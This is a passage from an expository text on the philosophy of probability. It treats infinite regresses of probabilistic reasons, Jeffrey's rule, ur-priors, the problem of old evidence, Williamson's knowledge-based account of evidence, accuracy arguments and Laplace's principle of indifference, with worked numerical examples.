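P(G0) = b + b(a − b) + b(a − b)² + ... + b(a − b)ⁿ⁻¹ + (a − b)ⁿ × P(Gn)

Only the last term contains an unknown probability. As long as a − b is less than 1, its powers shrink towards zero, and P(Gn) cannot exceed 1, so the last term shrinks to nothing as the chain gets longer. The other terms form a geometric series, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a − b. The sum of the endless series is b divided by 1 − (a − b):

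P(G0) = b / (1 − a + b)

With a = 3/4 and b = 3/8, this is (3/8) / (5/8) = 3/5. As a check, if a ground has a probability of 3/5, the proposition it supports has a probability of 3/4 × 3/5 + 3/8 × 2/5, which is also 3/5. So every proposition in the chain can have the same probability, and none has to be certain.

The unknown ground soon stops mattering. The table shows the lowest and highest values that P(G0) can have if the chain stops after a certain number of links and we know nothing about the last ground:

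| Links | P(G0) if the last ground is false | P(G0) if the last ground is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.568 | 0.621 |
| 4 | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| 5 | 0.596 | 0.603 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". Their own example is a bacterium named Barbara, which has a single parent and may carry some trait. Suppose that a bacterium carries the trait with probability 0.99 if its mother did and 0.04 if its mother did not. The formula then gives Barbara a probability of 0.04/0.05, or 0.8, of carrying it. Each link makes more difference to the next than in the first example, so the remote ancestor's influence takes longer to fade. With ten generations in between, Barbara's probability is 0.914 if the ancestor certainly had the trait and 0.345 if it certainly lacked it. With a hundred generations in between, the probabilities are 0.801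 and 0.796.

Barbara has only finitely many bacterial ancestors, since bacteria evolved from something else. But this hardly affects the calculation, because the influence of her ancestors becomes negligible long before we get back to the first bacterium.

A longer chain of reasons can lower the probability of its conclusion as well as raise it, because adding steps brings the probability closer to the value fixed by a and b. In this example, if the remote ancestor is certain to have had the trait, adding generations brings Barbara's probability down towards 0.8.

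### When the remote ground still matters

The older regress that worried philosophers was a chain of entailments, in which each proposition follows with certainty from the next. Atkinson and Peijnenburg compare it to a line of firefighters passing buckets. Abby gets her water from Boris, Boris gets his from Chris, and so on without end. If nobody stands at the lake, it seems no water can reach the fire. In a chain of probabilities, however, b can be above zero, as if rain could fill a bucket somewhere along the line.

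Now suppose that a = 1 and b = 0, so that each proposition is true if and only if the next one is. All the propositions then have the same probability, but the chain doesn't determine what it is, and the formula gives 0/0. Here we do have to know something about the ground.

The ground can also keep its influence when none of the links is quite an entailment, if they get close to entailment quickly enough. In the two chains below, the links get tighter as we go back. Each cell gives the probability of a proposition if its ground is true, and then if its ground is false:

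| | Ground fades | Ground keeps its influence |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 5/6 and 1/3 | 11/12 and 1/6 |
| Second link | 11/12 and 1/4 | 35/36 and 1/12 |
| Third link | 19/20 and 1/5 | 79/80 and 1/20 |
| Difference the ground makes after three links | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| Difference it makes in the limit | 0 | 1/2 |

To find how much the ground matters, we take the difference between the two probabilities at each link and multiply these differences. In the first chain they are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Their product goes to zero, so the probability of the first proposition settles at 3/4 whatever the probability of the ground. In the second chain the differences are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product approaches 1/2. The probability of the first proposition then tends to 3/8 plus half the probability of the ground, so it could be anywhere from 3/8 to 7/8. If the chain really is endless,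 there is no last ground whose probability would determine the value.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call a chain "exceptional" if the amounts by which the differences fall short of 1 have a finite sum over all the links. The sum is finite if these amounts shrink like 1/n², as in the second chain, but not if they shrink like 1/n, as in the first.

Lewis could rightly say that exceptional chains need a foundation, but that foundation doesn't have to be certain. If the second chain stopped at a ground with a probability of 1/2, the first proposition would have a probability close to 5/8. Any finite chain needs some probability for its last ground, but that probability can be less than 1.

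The philosopher Dennis Dieks has suggested, more charitably, that Lewis had in mind only chains where the second term can safely be ignored. Suppose, for example, that a person's title to a piece of land is valid only if the previous owner's title was valid, and that each transfer of a valid title has a 0.99 probability of being done correctly. Here b = 0, so multiplying the probabilities is correct. After a hundred transfers, the title has only about a 0.37 probability of being valid, even if the first owner's title was certain, and over an endless series of transfers the probability would fall to zero.

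Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Lewis never said he meant only these cases, though he had many opportunities to do so. They add that a proposition usually has some chance of being true even if the reason given for it is false. For example, it may rain even if the clouds someone pointed to were actually smoke. So Dieks's reading makes Lewis's argument correct for a special kind of chain, but it can't support the claim that every probability depends on a certainty.

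### Completing the chain

James Van Cleve defended Lewis in 1977 on different grounds. He argued that applying the rule of total probability infinitely many times is vicious, because we would have to finish before we could determine any probability at all. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that the process can be completed, in the sense that the series has an exact sum. The table of bounds suggests a further reply, that we don't need to complete it. If a and b are right, we know after five links that P(G0) is between 0.595 and 0.604, and no discovery about more distant grounds could move it outside that range.

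Other critics object that a person cannot have infinitely many reasons. Jeremy Gwiazda argued that calculating the limit of a series is different from giving all the reasons in it. Adam Podlaskowski and Joshua Smith imagined a man named Carl, who can calculate any probability but does not understand some of the propositions on his list. Carl may calculate a belief's probability correctly, but it would be odd to call him justified in holding that belief.

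Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree about Carl. They think good reasoning with probabilities has to respect the calculus, but that a calculation is not enough to justify a belief. They answer the worry about finite minds by saying that people can choose how accurate they want to be and stop when they have enough reasons. How many they need depends on the links. If a = 0.95 and b = 0.45, three intermediate reasons are enough to place the probability between 0.844 and 0.906. If a = 0.99 and b = 0.04, fifty intermediate reasons still leave a range from 0.742 to 0.815, and someone who can't keep track of that many will have to accept a rougher answer. In either case, the person can stop without assuming that the last reason is certain.

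These objections concern what it takes for a person to be justified, whereas Lewis argued that a chain of mere probabilities would have an impossible result. That claim is false no matter how many reasons a person can hold in mind.

### Where the conditional probabilities come from

A more serious difficulty is that the calculation takes a and b for granted. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* makes this point with a version of the bacterium example in which a = 0.99 and b = 0.02, which gives 2/3. Anyone who knows that these two probabilities hold in every generation can deduce the 2/3 in a few lines, as above. Their justification comes from knowing a and b, not from an endless series of beliefs, each about one ancestor and each resting on the next.

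Suppose someone does reason in the second way. They believe that Barbara has the trait because her mother probably had it, that her mother had it because her grandmother probably did, and so on. Each belief still depends on another that needs support. Although a and b together entail the answer, this does not help someone who has not based their belief on them. The paper concludes that the example gives no reason to think an endless regress can justify anything.

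It also argues that foundationalists can accept the mathematics. A foundationalist holds that all justified beliefs rest on basic beliefs, which do not get their justification from other beliefs. If some basic beliefs justify the values of a and b, and these values determine the probability of the target, then the target still rests on basic beliefs, but they support the links of the chain rather than its far end.

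Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that the conditional probabilities a and b come from observation and experiment. For example, researchers could count how many daughters of mothers with the trait also have it, and do the same for mothers without it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher objected that a conditional probability is a ratio of unconditional ones, so we would need to know those first. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer, much as Hájek does, that one can take conditional probabilities as basic. They also allow that someone may question a or b and support it with a further chain of probabilities. They assume that there is a real world and that facts about it can support probabilities, and they do not claim to refute a sceptic who doubts all observation.

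That assumption is reasonable for bacteria, but it makes the result much less useful against the circularity objection. Someone has to count some bacteria and then infer that a and b will be about the same in others. By premise (3), that inference already requires a prior. An endless chain shows that probabilities don't have to depend on anything certain, but not how a person who has observed nothing could have arrived at a and b.

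One of the four replies to the objection was that no first step is needed, because inquirers always start with existing opinions. The mathematics partly supports this reply, since a series of probable opinions without a first member can be consistent. But a person's history does have a beginning. When Yudkowsky's baby receives the first datum, it has no long series of earlier inferences over which the influence of a starting point could have faded. With a single link and the values 3/4 and 3/8, the answer ranges from 0.375 to 0.75, depending on how probable the ground is.

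### Learning from a glimpse

Someone might also think that evidence has to be certain because conditionalizing on a ball being black leaves no credence that it is white. This is reasonable in good light, but in poor light the observer may only have become more confident that the ball is black.

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out a rule for revising probabilities on evidence that is itself uncertain. C. I. Lewis had thought this impossible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science*.

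Suppose that someone indoors thinks rain has a probability of 0.8 if the sky is dark and 0.2 if it is not. They begin with a credence of 0.5 that the sky is dark, so their credence in rain is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Then they catch a glimpse of the sky through a dirty window. It looks rather dark, and their credence in a dark sky goes up to 0.7. Jeffrey's rule gives the new credence in rain:

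new P(rain) = P(rain|dark) × new P(dark) + P(rain|not dark) × new P(not dark)

= 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

This is the rule of total probability again, with new values for the evidence. The second term, which Lewis had left out, contributes 0.06. The rule works by scaling groups of possibilities up or down:

| | Before the glimpse | After the glimpse |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, rain | 0.40 | 0.56 |
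| Dark, no rain | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Not dark, rain | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Not dark, no rain | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The probabilities of the two possibilities with a dark sky have been multiplied by 1.4, and those of the other two by 0.6. If the glimpse had made the person certain that the sky was dark, the other two would have fallen to zero, as in ordinary conditionalization, and Jeffrey's rule would have given 0.8 for rain. So conditionalization is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which the new probability of the evidence is 1.

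The rule applies only if the glimpse changes the person's opinion about the sky without changing how probable they think rain is if the sky is dark, or if it is not. This condition would fail if they had also seen people in the street putting up umbrellas, because umbrellas are evidence of rain even for someone who already knows what the sky looks like. In that case, 0.62 would be too low.

Jeffrey's rule also allows people to change their minds about their evidence. Conditionalizing can never lower a probability of 1, so someone who has conditionalized on "the sky is dark" cannot later correct for a tinted window by conditionalizing again. If they had instead set the probability of a dark sky at only 0.7, they could clean the window, look again and lower it to 0.1, which would reduce their credence in rain to 0.26.

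Jeffrey came to defend radical probabilism, the view that people need not be certain of any fact about the world. In his words, it is "probabilities all the way down". On this view, the body of knowledge in premise (1) may have to be something weaker than knowledge, because the 0.62 depends on a credence of 0.7 that the sky is dark, and the person doesn't know that it is dark.

### Whether anything is simply given

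Lewis would not have accepted "the sky is dark" as an example of something certain, because he attributed certainty to the immediate data of the senses, which he called the given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* explains that he distinguished three elements in perceptual knowledge: the given, the act of interpreting it, and the concept used to interpret it. A person who sees a table is aware of colours and shapes. In taking them to be a table, the person expects further experiences, such as feeling something solid on reaching out. That expectation could turn out to be wrong, so the judgment that there is a table is only probable.

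He could therefore have said instead that the person is certain of how the sky looked to them through the window, and that a sky that looks like that has a 0.7 probability of being dark. The person can then conditionalize in the ordinary way on a proposition about how it looked, without a special rule.

This works if the person has such a proposition and had a conditional probability for it beforehand. In practice, people can seldom describe exactly how something looked. If they use a word such as "greyish", they are comparing the experience with others, and they could be wrong about the comparison. If they do not describe it at all, there may be no proposition to condition on in P(dark|...). Lewis's distinction between the given and its interpretation makes this problem hard to avoid, because whatever makes an experience usable as a premise seems to belong to the interpretation.

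The philosopher William Alston, whose view Atkinson and Peijnenburg discuss, separated experiences from beliefs about them. If someone bases a belief on another belief, we can ask whether that other belief is justified, but we can't ask this about an experience, because experiences aren't the sort of thing that can be justified or unjustified. On this view, a chain of reasons could stop at an experience without needing an infallible belief. Atkinson and Peijnenburg note that if we represent the experience by a true proposition with a probability of 1, the second term in the rule of total probability disappears. The probability calculus allows a certain ground of this sort, but Lewis was wrong to think that it requires one.

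Alston's idea also fits Jeffrey's rule, perhaps better than it fits Lewis's view. The glimpse may raise a person's credence in a dark sky from 0.5 to 0.7 without the person inferring this from any proposition about how the sky looked. In that case, the experience changes the person's credence without making any proposition certain.

Even so, the 0.7 depends on the person's earlier credence as well as on the glimpse. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the odds of a dark sky from 1:1 to 7:3, which multiplies them by 7/3. If the same glimpse multiplied the odds by the same amount for someone who started with a credence of 0.9, their odds would go from 9:1 to 21:1, a credence of about 0.95. Jeffrey's rule explains how a change in credence in "dark" should change credence in "rain", but people still need some other account of how large the first change should be, and that seems to depend on what they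 thought before they looked.

If this is right, the word "only" must be removed from premise (2). People get some information about the world without inferring it, whether we describe this as Lewis's given, Keynes's direct knowledge, or a change in credence caused by experience. Lewis was right that inference needs some input that is not itself inferred, but wrong that this input must be certain. The remaining premise is that people need probable inference to learn about anything *beyond* what they are now observing, such as the next ball, the contents of the urn or tomorrow's weather.

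This weaker premise is still enough for the circularity objection, as Huemer's version suggested. A baby may see directly, and even with certainty, that a ball is black, but it cannot see by looking at the ball how likely the next one is to be black, given that this one is.

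## The first observation and the probabilities held before it

Suppose the first thing the baby ever observes is a black ball drawn from an urn. Whether this makes a second black ball more probable depends on the baby's prior, meaning the probabilities it held before the draw. An "equal sequences" prior gives every sequence of colours the same probability. An "equal proportions" prior gives every possible number of black balls the same probability. In two draws, zero, one and two black balls then get 1/3 each, and the two orders in which a single black ball can appear get 1/6 each. The "ten of each" prior is the one from the barrel example, with ten balls of each colour and none put back.

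| Prior | Black, black | Black, white | White, black | White, white | Second black, given first black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sequences | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Equal proportions | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ten of each | 9/38 | 10/38 | 10/38 | 9/38 | 9/19 |

Before the first draw, the probability that the second ball is black is 1/2 under all three priors. Drawing a black ball first raises that probability to 2/3 when all proportions are equally likely, lowers it slightly to 9/19 when there are ten balls of each color, and leaves it at 1/2 when all sequences are equally likely.

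The disagreement continues as more balls are drawn. After five black balls in a row, the probability that the sixth is black is 6/7 if all proportions were equally probable at the start, 1/3 if the urn began with ten balls of each color, and still 1/2 if all sequences were equally probable. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, makes the same point with emeralds that may be green or blue. Someone who starts with all sequences equally probable and sees that the first 99 of 100 emeralds are green still assigns a probability of 1/2 to the last one being green. Under this prior, the emeralds' colors are independent, like tosses of a fair coin, so no emerald is evidence about any other. Neth finds it "a bit alien" that Bayesians settle how to respond to evidence before they see any.

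Yudkowsky, in *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, shows how to turn a rule for predicting the next ball into a complete prior. On equal proportions, if b of the first n balls were black, the next is black with probability (b + 1)/(n + 2). To find the probability of black, white, white, black, black, we apply the rule before each draw and multiply the results:

1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60

Doing this for every sequence gives the whole prior. Dividing the probability of a sequence by the probability of the same sequence without its last observation gives back the rule. A prior over sequences and a rule for learning from them therefore contain the same information.

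The ten-of-each prior requires knowing something about the urn, so the baby cannot have it. The other two priors require no such knowledge, and Carnap later derived both 1/2 and 2/3 from the structure of a formal language. But the baby needs one of them, or some other prior, before the black ball can be evidence of anything.

### Ur-priors

An ur-prior is a probability function that comes before all empirical evidence and fixes the right response to any evidence. Ur-prior conditionalization is the rule that a person's credences should always equal the ur-prior conditional on their current evidence:

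cr(H) = up(H|current evidence)

Here cr is the person's credence and up is the ur-prior. Ordinary conditionalization instead starts from the credences the person had just before the latest evidence. The two rules agree as long as the person never forgets anything or makes a mistake.

Ordinary conditionalization and ur-prior conditionalization can give different results when someone makes a mistake or forgets evidence. Suppose that the observer with the two urns sees a black ball and mistakenly sets the probability of urn A to 1/4 instead of 3/4. They replace the ball and draw black again. Ordinary conditionalization on the second ball takes them from 1/4 to 1/2, which is still wrong because of the first mistake. Ur-prior conditionalization conditionalizes the original function on both balls, which gives the correct 9/10. Meacham gives a case of forgetting in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization,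 and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*. Someone sees a fair coin land heads, becomes certain of heads and later forgets the result. It seems that their credence should return to 1/2, but ordinary conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1. Ur-prior conditionalization can, because the result is no longer part of their evidence.

Meacham distinguishes three things that philosophers have meant by an ur-prior.

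The prior may be the set of credences the person actually started with, or it may be any function that fits their credences over time. On the second reading, the rule of conditionalization requires only that there be a single function which, conditional on the person's evidence at each moment, gives their credences at that moment. The person need never have had that function in mind, and several functions may fit equally well.

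On the remaining reading, the ur-prior represents the person's present standards for judging evidence, or roughly what they find plausible apart from any evidence. Philosophers have identified these standards with a person's dispositions to form beliefs, opinions about what they ought to believe, or intentions. Unlike starting credences, standards can change. Two scientists may agree on all the data but favour different theories because one cares more about simplicity and the other about unifying separate phenomena. If either comes to care more about simplicity, that scientist's credences may reasonably change without new evidence.

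Each reading has a bare version and a loaded one. In the bare version, the function can be whatever one the person has, or whatever one fits. In the loaded version, it must also satisfy a further norm of rationality, such as David Lewis's rule about chances. If a person's starting credences or standards break that norm, they must use the nearest rational function instead.

The difference is large for the baby, whose prior, on Yudkowsky's account, is a set of dispositions to form beliefs. Meacham notes that the bare version is then trivial, because it only requires people to adopt the credences they are disposed to adopt. A baby disposed to conclude from one black ball that all other balls are white would satisfy it. The loaded version can rule this out, but its supporters must supply and defend a list of norms for first functions.

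### A subject with no beginning and a subject that begins with evidence

A subject that has always existed helps to separate the readings. It has no first moment and therefore no starting credences, so the bare version of the starting-credence reading does not constrain it at all. This seems wrong, because a being can reason badly however long it has been alive. The loaded version does slightly better because it limits the subject to rational functions, but the subject may use any of them, since all are equally near when there are no starting credences to approximate. The other two readings apply without difficulty, provided that the subject has standards.

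The other subject already has evidence when it comes into existence. Meacham imagines a robot that has a proposition E in its memory when someone first switches it on. Its starting credences give E a probability of 1. If someone later wipes its memory, the starting-credence reading still requires it to be certain of E, although it no longer has any evidence for E.

The fitting-function reading handles the wiped memory, but has trouble with a robot that never lacks the evidence E, that the first ball was black. Suppose the robot always gives the next ball a probability of 2/3 of being black. Any function that fits must give a black next ball a probability of 2/3 conditional on E. But since the robot never lacks E, its credences don't determine the probability conditional on a white first ball. One fitting function might make it 1/3, in which case E supports a black next ball. Others might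 make it 2/3, so that E is irrelevant, or 1, so that E counts against a black next ball. All these functions agree with every credence the robot ever has, so on this reading there is no fact about what its evidence supports.

The baby's case has a similar gap. If the baby had no credences before the first ball, any coherent credence it adopts afterwards will fit some probability function. On the bare version of this reading, therefore, no first inference by the baby could count as a mistake.

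Standards avoid both problems, because the robot can be certain of E while having standards on which E is not certain in advance. Meacham considers the loaded version of this reading the most promising of the six, but it has difficulties. Its defenders have to explain what standards are and how to measure which rational function is nearest to them. There may also be ties. Suppose that equal sequences and equal proportions are equally near to a person's standards. If the rule allows either one at any time, the person can switch between 1/2 and 2/3 for no reason. If it requires them to pick one for life, a single lapse makes the rule impossible to satisfy from then on, and it no longer gives guidance. If it favours one, it needs a further reason to do so. Philosophers who think that each body of evidence permits only one set of credences can deny that ties occur, but they still have to say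 which function is rational.

New ideas are a further difficulty for any probability function that is supposed to come before everything else. In an example of Meacham's, someone gives theory T a probability of 0.4 and theory U a probability of 0.6, and then hears of a third theory, V, that would also explain the facts. They may have no probability for V, and because T and U already add up to 1, there is none left to give it. In *Lecture 2* of the Locke Lectures at Oxford, Pettigrew (2025) proposes that such a person is back at the beginning of their epistemic life, and must pick a new prior over the larger set of possibilities and then update it on everything they have learned so far. If this is right, the problem of the first probability returns whenever someone thinks of a theory they had not considered before.

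### The problem of old evidence

The robot's trouble is an extreme case of one that affects everyone. Long before Einstein published general relativity in 1915, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory accounts for the extra shift, and physicists regard this as strong evidence for it. But if physicists were already certain of the shift, they gave it a probability of 1. Conditioning on a proposition E that has a probability of 1 changes nothing, just as with a tautology:

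P(H|E) = P(H)

On the usual definition, E supports H if it raises the probability of H. This means that nothing a person already knows can support anything. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980. Colin Howson, who had defended subjective Bayesianism for decades, eventually decided that the problem had no solution within that view. Mayo (2017), in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence*, quotes his conclusion that the subjective theory, as a foundation for a logic of confirmation, "must be accounted a failure".

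Daniel Garber suggested that Einstein became more confident in the theory because he discovered that it entails the shift, which was already known. This may well describe what happened in 1915. But it doesn't explain how the shift itself can support the theory today, for physicists who have known about both the shift and the entailment since they were students.

Howson earlier proposed asking what credence a person would have in H if they did not know E. It is often unclear what else would then be different. Meacham repeats Patrick Maher's example of an author who knows that her books are popular and takes this as a sign that they are important. If she did not know that they were popular, she would not think that popularity was a sign of importance. The proposal therefore implies that popularity is not evidence of importance for her, even though she actually thinks it is.

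Another idea is to measure support using the person's credence before they learned E, but this makes support depend on the order of learning. Let H be "at least one of the two balls is black". If the observer first sees that the first ball is black, H becomes certain, so seeing that the second is black adds nothing. If they had looked at the second ball first, only that ball would have supported H. Yet surely both balls support it. Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson avoid this by using a credence function from before the person had any evidence relevant to H, and adding only the background that the question takes for granted. This handles nearly every case, but not that of the robot that had E from the start. Meacham replaces the early credences with an ur-prior, which need not have been anyone's credences at any time.

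Some statisticians deny that there is a problem. In a comment on Mayo's article, Bill Jefferys argues that an unconditional P(E) is meaningless. E has a probability of 1 given that we know E, but we can also ask for its probability given information that does not include E. This is Jaynes's view, and it is a good reply to the algebra. But it requires a value for P(E|X), where X leaves out E, which the person may always have known. That value can't be one of their actual credences, so it has to come from a probability function that is prior to their evidence.

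### Why agreement now is not enough

Huber (2005), in *Subjective Probabilities as Basis for Scientific Reasoning?*, shows that the problem arises even when the evidence is uncertain. Someone without her glasses thinks she sees her Scottish friend Stephen wearing a kilt. Let E be "Stephen wears a kilt" and H be "all Scots wear kilts". Her credence in E is 0.6, and it rises to 0.9 when she puts on her glasses and looks again.

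Suppose that H has a probability of 0.1 if E is true and, since Stephen is a Scot, 0 if E is false. When she puts on her glasses, her credence in E rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so by Jeffrey's rule her credence in H rises from 0.06 to 0.09. If we measure E's support for H by how much becoming certain of E would raise the probability of H, the support falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The surer she is that Stephen is wearing a kilt, the less his kilt supports the hypothesis, and once she is certain, as with old evidence, the support is zero.

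Huber's preferred correction compares her present credence in H with her very first one, in a case where only her credence in E has changed in between. The table shows three people whose present credences are exactly the same, with 0.9 for E and 0.09 for H:

| First credence in E | First credence in H | Present credence in H | Support for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
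| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.090 | −0.005 |

The kilt supports H for one person, is neutral for another and counts against H for a third, because they started with different probabilities. On the subjective account, all coherent starting probabilities are equally good, so a suitable choice of them can produce any of these three results.

Bayesians usually answer worries about priors by pointing out that people who start with different priors tend to converge as evidence accumulates. Huber replies that even quick convergence would not help here, because it only makes people's present credences alike. The measure of support also depends on their first credences, so the three people in the table disagree about whether E supports H even though they already agree completely about E and H.

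One might choose a measure of support that does not use first credences, such as the difference between P(H|E) and P(H|not E), which is 0.1 for all three people. Huber argues that this measure also depends on the first function, since Jeffrey's rule never changes these two conditional probabilities and so the person must have had them from the start. The argument seems weaker here, because people who had come to agree on both conditional probabilities would also agree on how much E supports H. But the measure has another problem, with old evidence. Once E is certain, "not E" has a probability of 0, and the ratio formula gives P(H|not E) no value. Even if we follow Hájek and allow it a value, the person's present unconditional credences do not determine that value.

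### Evidence as knowledge

If every cure needs a function that comes before the evidence, one response is to accept such a function and deny that it has to be anybody's credence. Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, restates an account of this kind from the book *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). A person's evidence is exactly what they know, and the probability of H for them is an initial function P conditional on all of it:

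probability of H on a person's evidence = P(H|K)

where K is the conjunction of every truth that the person knows.

Williamson argues that a person's evidence is what they know, based on how we use evidence. We use it to rule out hypotheses inconsistent with it, we explain it with hypotheses, and we conditionalize on it. All three uses require evidence to consist of true propositions, because false evidence could rule out a true hypothesis. The person must also have access to the evidence, and Williamson takes this access to be knowledge. As Broad had noted, true evidence can still make a falsehood highly probable, for instance when someone skilfully frames an innocent woman.

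The account treats old evidence simply. If a physicist knows a fact about Mercury's orbit (E), E has probability 1 on their evidence. But its probability under P itself can be lower, and E supports Einstein's theory (H) if P(H|E) is greater than P(H). If the baby sees that the ball is black, and so knows it, the baby's evidence includes "the ball is black". The baby doesn't need beliefs about how the ball looked, though C. I. Lewis would have required them.

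The drawback appears when perception goes wrong. Suppose a demon gives someone an experience exactly like seeing blood on a knife. They believe there is blood on the knife, but they don't know it, because it is false. Thomas Kelly objects that this person may not have formed any belief about appearances, and may then know nothing that supports their belief about the knife. Yet that belief seems more reasonable than one they adopted on a whim. Williamson accepts that it lacks evidence. He explains the difference by saying that the person is using good habits of perception, which would normally produce knowledge, in unlucky circumstances.

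In *Probability and Scepticism*, Weatherson objects that counting everything we know as evidence stretches the concept of evidence too far, since people know some things about the future. If the observer has drawn enough black balls to know that the next will be black, then "the next ball is black" is already part of their evidence and has a probability of 1, just like the draws from which they inferred it. This makes it hard to use the prediction's probability on their total evidence to measure how strongly the past draws support it. We have to go back to P and ask how probable the prediction is given the draws alone.

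A great deal depends on what P measures. In his 2000 book, Williamson described it as something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses before any investigation. P is not the credence function of any actual person. Williamson also denies that it is the credence a perfectly rational person would have, because imagining such a person can change the facts in question. For example, "no perfectly rational person exists" is very probable on our evidence, but a perfectly rational person would hardly find it probable.

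Whether this breaks the rule that probability is relative to knowledge depends on which probabilities we mean. P(H|K) changes when the person learns or forgets something, but P(H) has the same value whatever anyone knows. We can write P(H) as P(H|T), where T is a tautology, to satisfy the wording of Keynes's thesis, but T doesn't affect the value. Williamson's account therefore accepts premise (1) of the circularity objection for the probabilities that people have on their evidence, but not for the function P from which those probabilities are derived. If this exception is legitimate, there is no circle, because the first probability doesn't have to come from an earlier inference. Before the first ball, the baby has no empirical knowledge, so the probability of H on its evidence is P(H).

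Keynes would still have wanted the baby to know how strongly the black ball supports its conclusion. Williamson's account makes this hard to insist on, because people often can't know what their own evidence is. He gives the example of a zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra. The visitor doesn't know that the animal is a zebra, but can't tell that they don't know this, so they may be wrong about how probable things are on their evidence. Williamson argues that rival accounts have the same problem, since people are often unsure about their own inner states too.

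However, the account gives no procedure for finding the values of P. Nothing in it determines whether the probability of a second black ball after the first is 1/2 or 2/3. Pettigrew doubts that such a function exists. When we call a hypothesis intrinsically plausible, we may only be reporting that most people find it so, perhaps because humans have similar minds or similar attitudes to the risk of error. This would explain why such judgments are vague, which is harder to explain if they describe one exact function. But it would also make plausibility a fact about people, and we could not say that the shared opinion was mistaken.

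### Accuracy and the first function

Pettigrew's main objection is to ask what a person loses if their credences fail to match the probabilities on their evidence. The obvious answer is accuracy, and there is a well-known argument that conditionalizing is the best way to pursue it. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of x that the second ball will be black then has an inaccuracy of (1 − x)² if the ball is black and x² if it is white.

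Consider someone whose prior is equal proportions and who is deciding in advance what credence to adopt if the first ball is black. By their own lights, the second ball would then be black with probability 2/3, so the penalty they expect is:

2/3 × (1 − x)² + 1/3 × x²

The expected penalty is lowest at x = 2/3, where it is about 0.222, compared with 0.25 at x = 1/2. So someone whose conditional credence is 2/3 expects to do best by conditionalizing. But so does someone who starts by giving every sequence equal probability. For them, conditionalizing means x = 1/2, with an expected penalty of 0.25, compared with about 0.278 for x = 2/3. The argument shows that people should conditionalize their own credences. If the ur-prior is not a person's own credence function, the argument gives them no reason to follow it.

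Accuracy can even count against ur-prior conditionalization where it differs from the ordinary rule. The person who has just seen the coin land heads, and knows they will soon forget, is certain of heads. They therefore expect no penalty if they stay certain and a penalty of 0.25 if they go back to 1/2. A defender can answer that the person no longer has this point of view after forgetting, and that 1/2 was the best unconditional plan before the toss. That may be right, but it puts an earlier point of view ahead of a later, better informed one, and the accuracy argument contains no reason to do so.

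There is also an accuracy argument against changing one's standards back and forth, which the standards reading may allow. Suppose that the first ball was black and someone's credence in a black second ball is 1/2 today and 2/3 tomorrow, with no new evidence. The penalties for the two days add up to about 0.361 if the second ball is black and 0.694 if it is white. A steady credence of 7/12 would give lower totals in both cases, about 0.347 and 0.681. Pettigrew concludes that each change might be permissible when it happens, but a policy of changing back and forth is not.

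Williamson's version has a further problem, because people can't always tell what their evidence is. Miriam Schoenfield has shown that the plan with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the proposition that one has learned E, which may not be equivalent to E. Suppose that nine in ten of the animals that look like zebras are zebras, and the rest are painted mules. On Williamson's account, a visitor who sees a real zebra knows what it is and should be certain. A visitor who sees a mule knows only that it looks like a zebra, and should have a credence of 0.9 that it is one. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.081. But only visitors looking at mules have this weaker evidence, so a plan that gave "zebra" a credence of 0 in response to it would have an expected penalty of zero. No visitor could deliberately follow that plan, since those who see mules don't realise that their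 evidence is weaker. The rule with the best expected accuracy therefore differs from Williamson's, and people could not use it.

Whatever a person expects, which first function is in fact more accurate depends on the urn. If every ball in it is black, the penalty after a black first ball is about 0.111 for someone who started with equal proportions and 0.25 for someone who started with equal sequences. If half the balls are black and each is replaced after it is drawn, equal sequences does better, with an average penalty of 0.25 compared with 0.278 for equal proportions. The baby cannot use this comparison to choose between the two, because it has not yet learned anything about the urn.

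## Equal probabilities from ignorance

The equal sequences and equal proportions priors both rest on the idea that a person can get a probability from having no reason to expect one thing more than another. The first gives the same probability to each order of colours, and the second to each number of black balls, because the baby has no reason to favour any of them. If this works, it answers the circularity objection, because the baby is already ignorant in this way before its first datum.

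### Laplace's definition

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made this idea part of the definition of probability. In the classical account, which he set out in 1814, we divide a situation into "equally possible" cases. The probability of an event is the number of cases in which it happens divided by the total number of cases. A die roll has six cases, and three of them are even numbers, so the probability of an even number is 3/6.

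The definition looks circular. Possibility does not seem to come in degrees, so "equally possible" can apparently only mean "equally probable", and probability is what Laplace was defining. Laplace explained that cases are equally possible when we are equally uncertain about them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on interpretations of probability asks what equal uncertainty could mean other than giving the cases equal probability.

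The usual reply is to stop treating equal possibility as part of a definition. If a probability is a rational credence, Laplace needed a rule about which credences are rational, and the principle of indifference is one. Under this principle, a person whose evidence gives no more reason to expect one possibility than another should have the same credence in both. Keynes named the principle, although he was one of its critics. It connects evidence with credence without defining either, and unlike a definition, it could turn out to be wrong.

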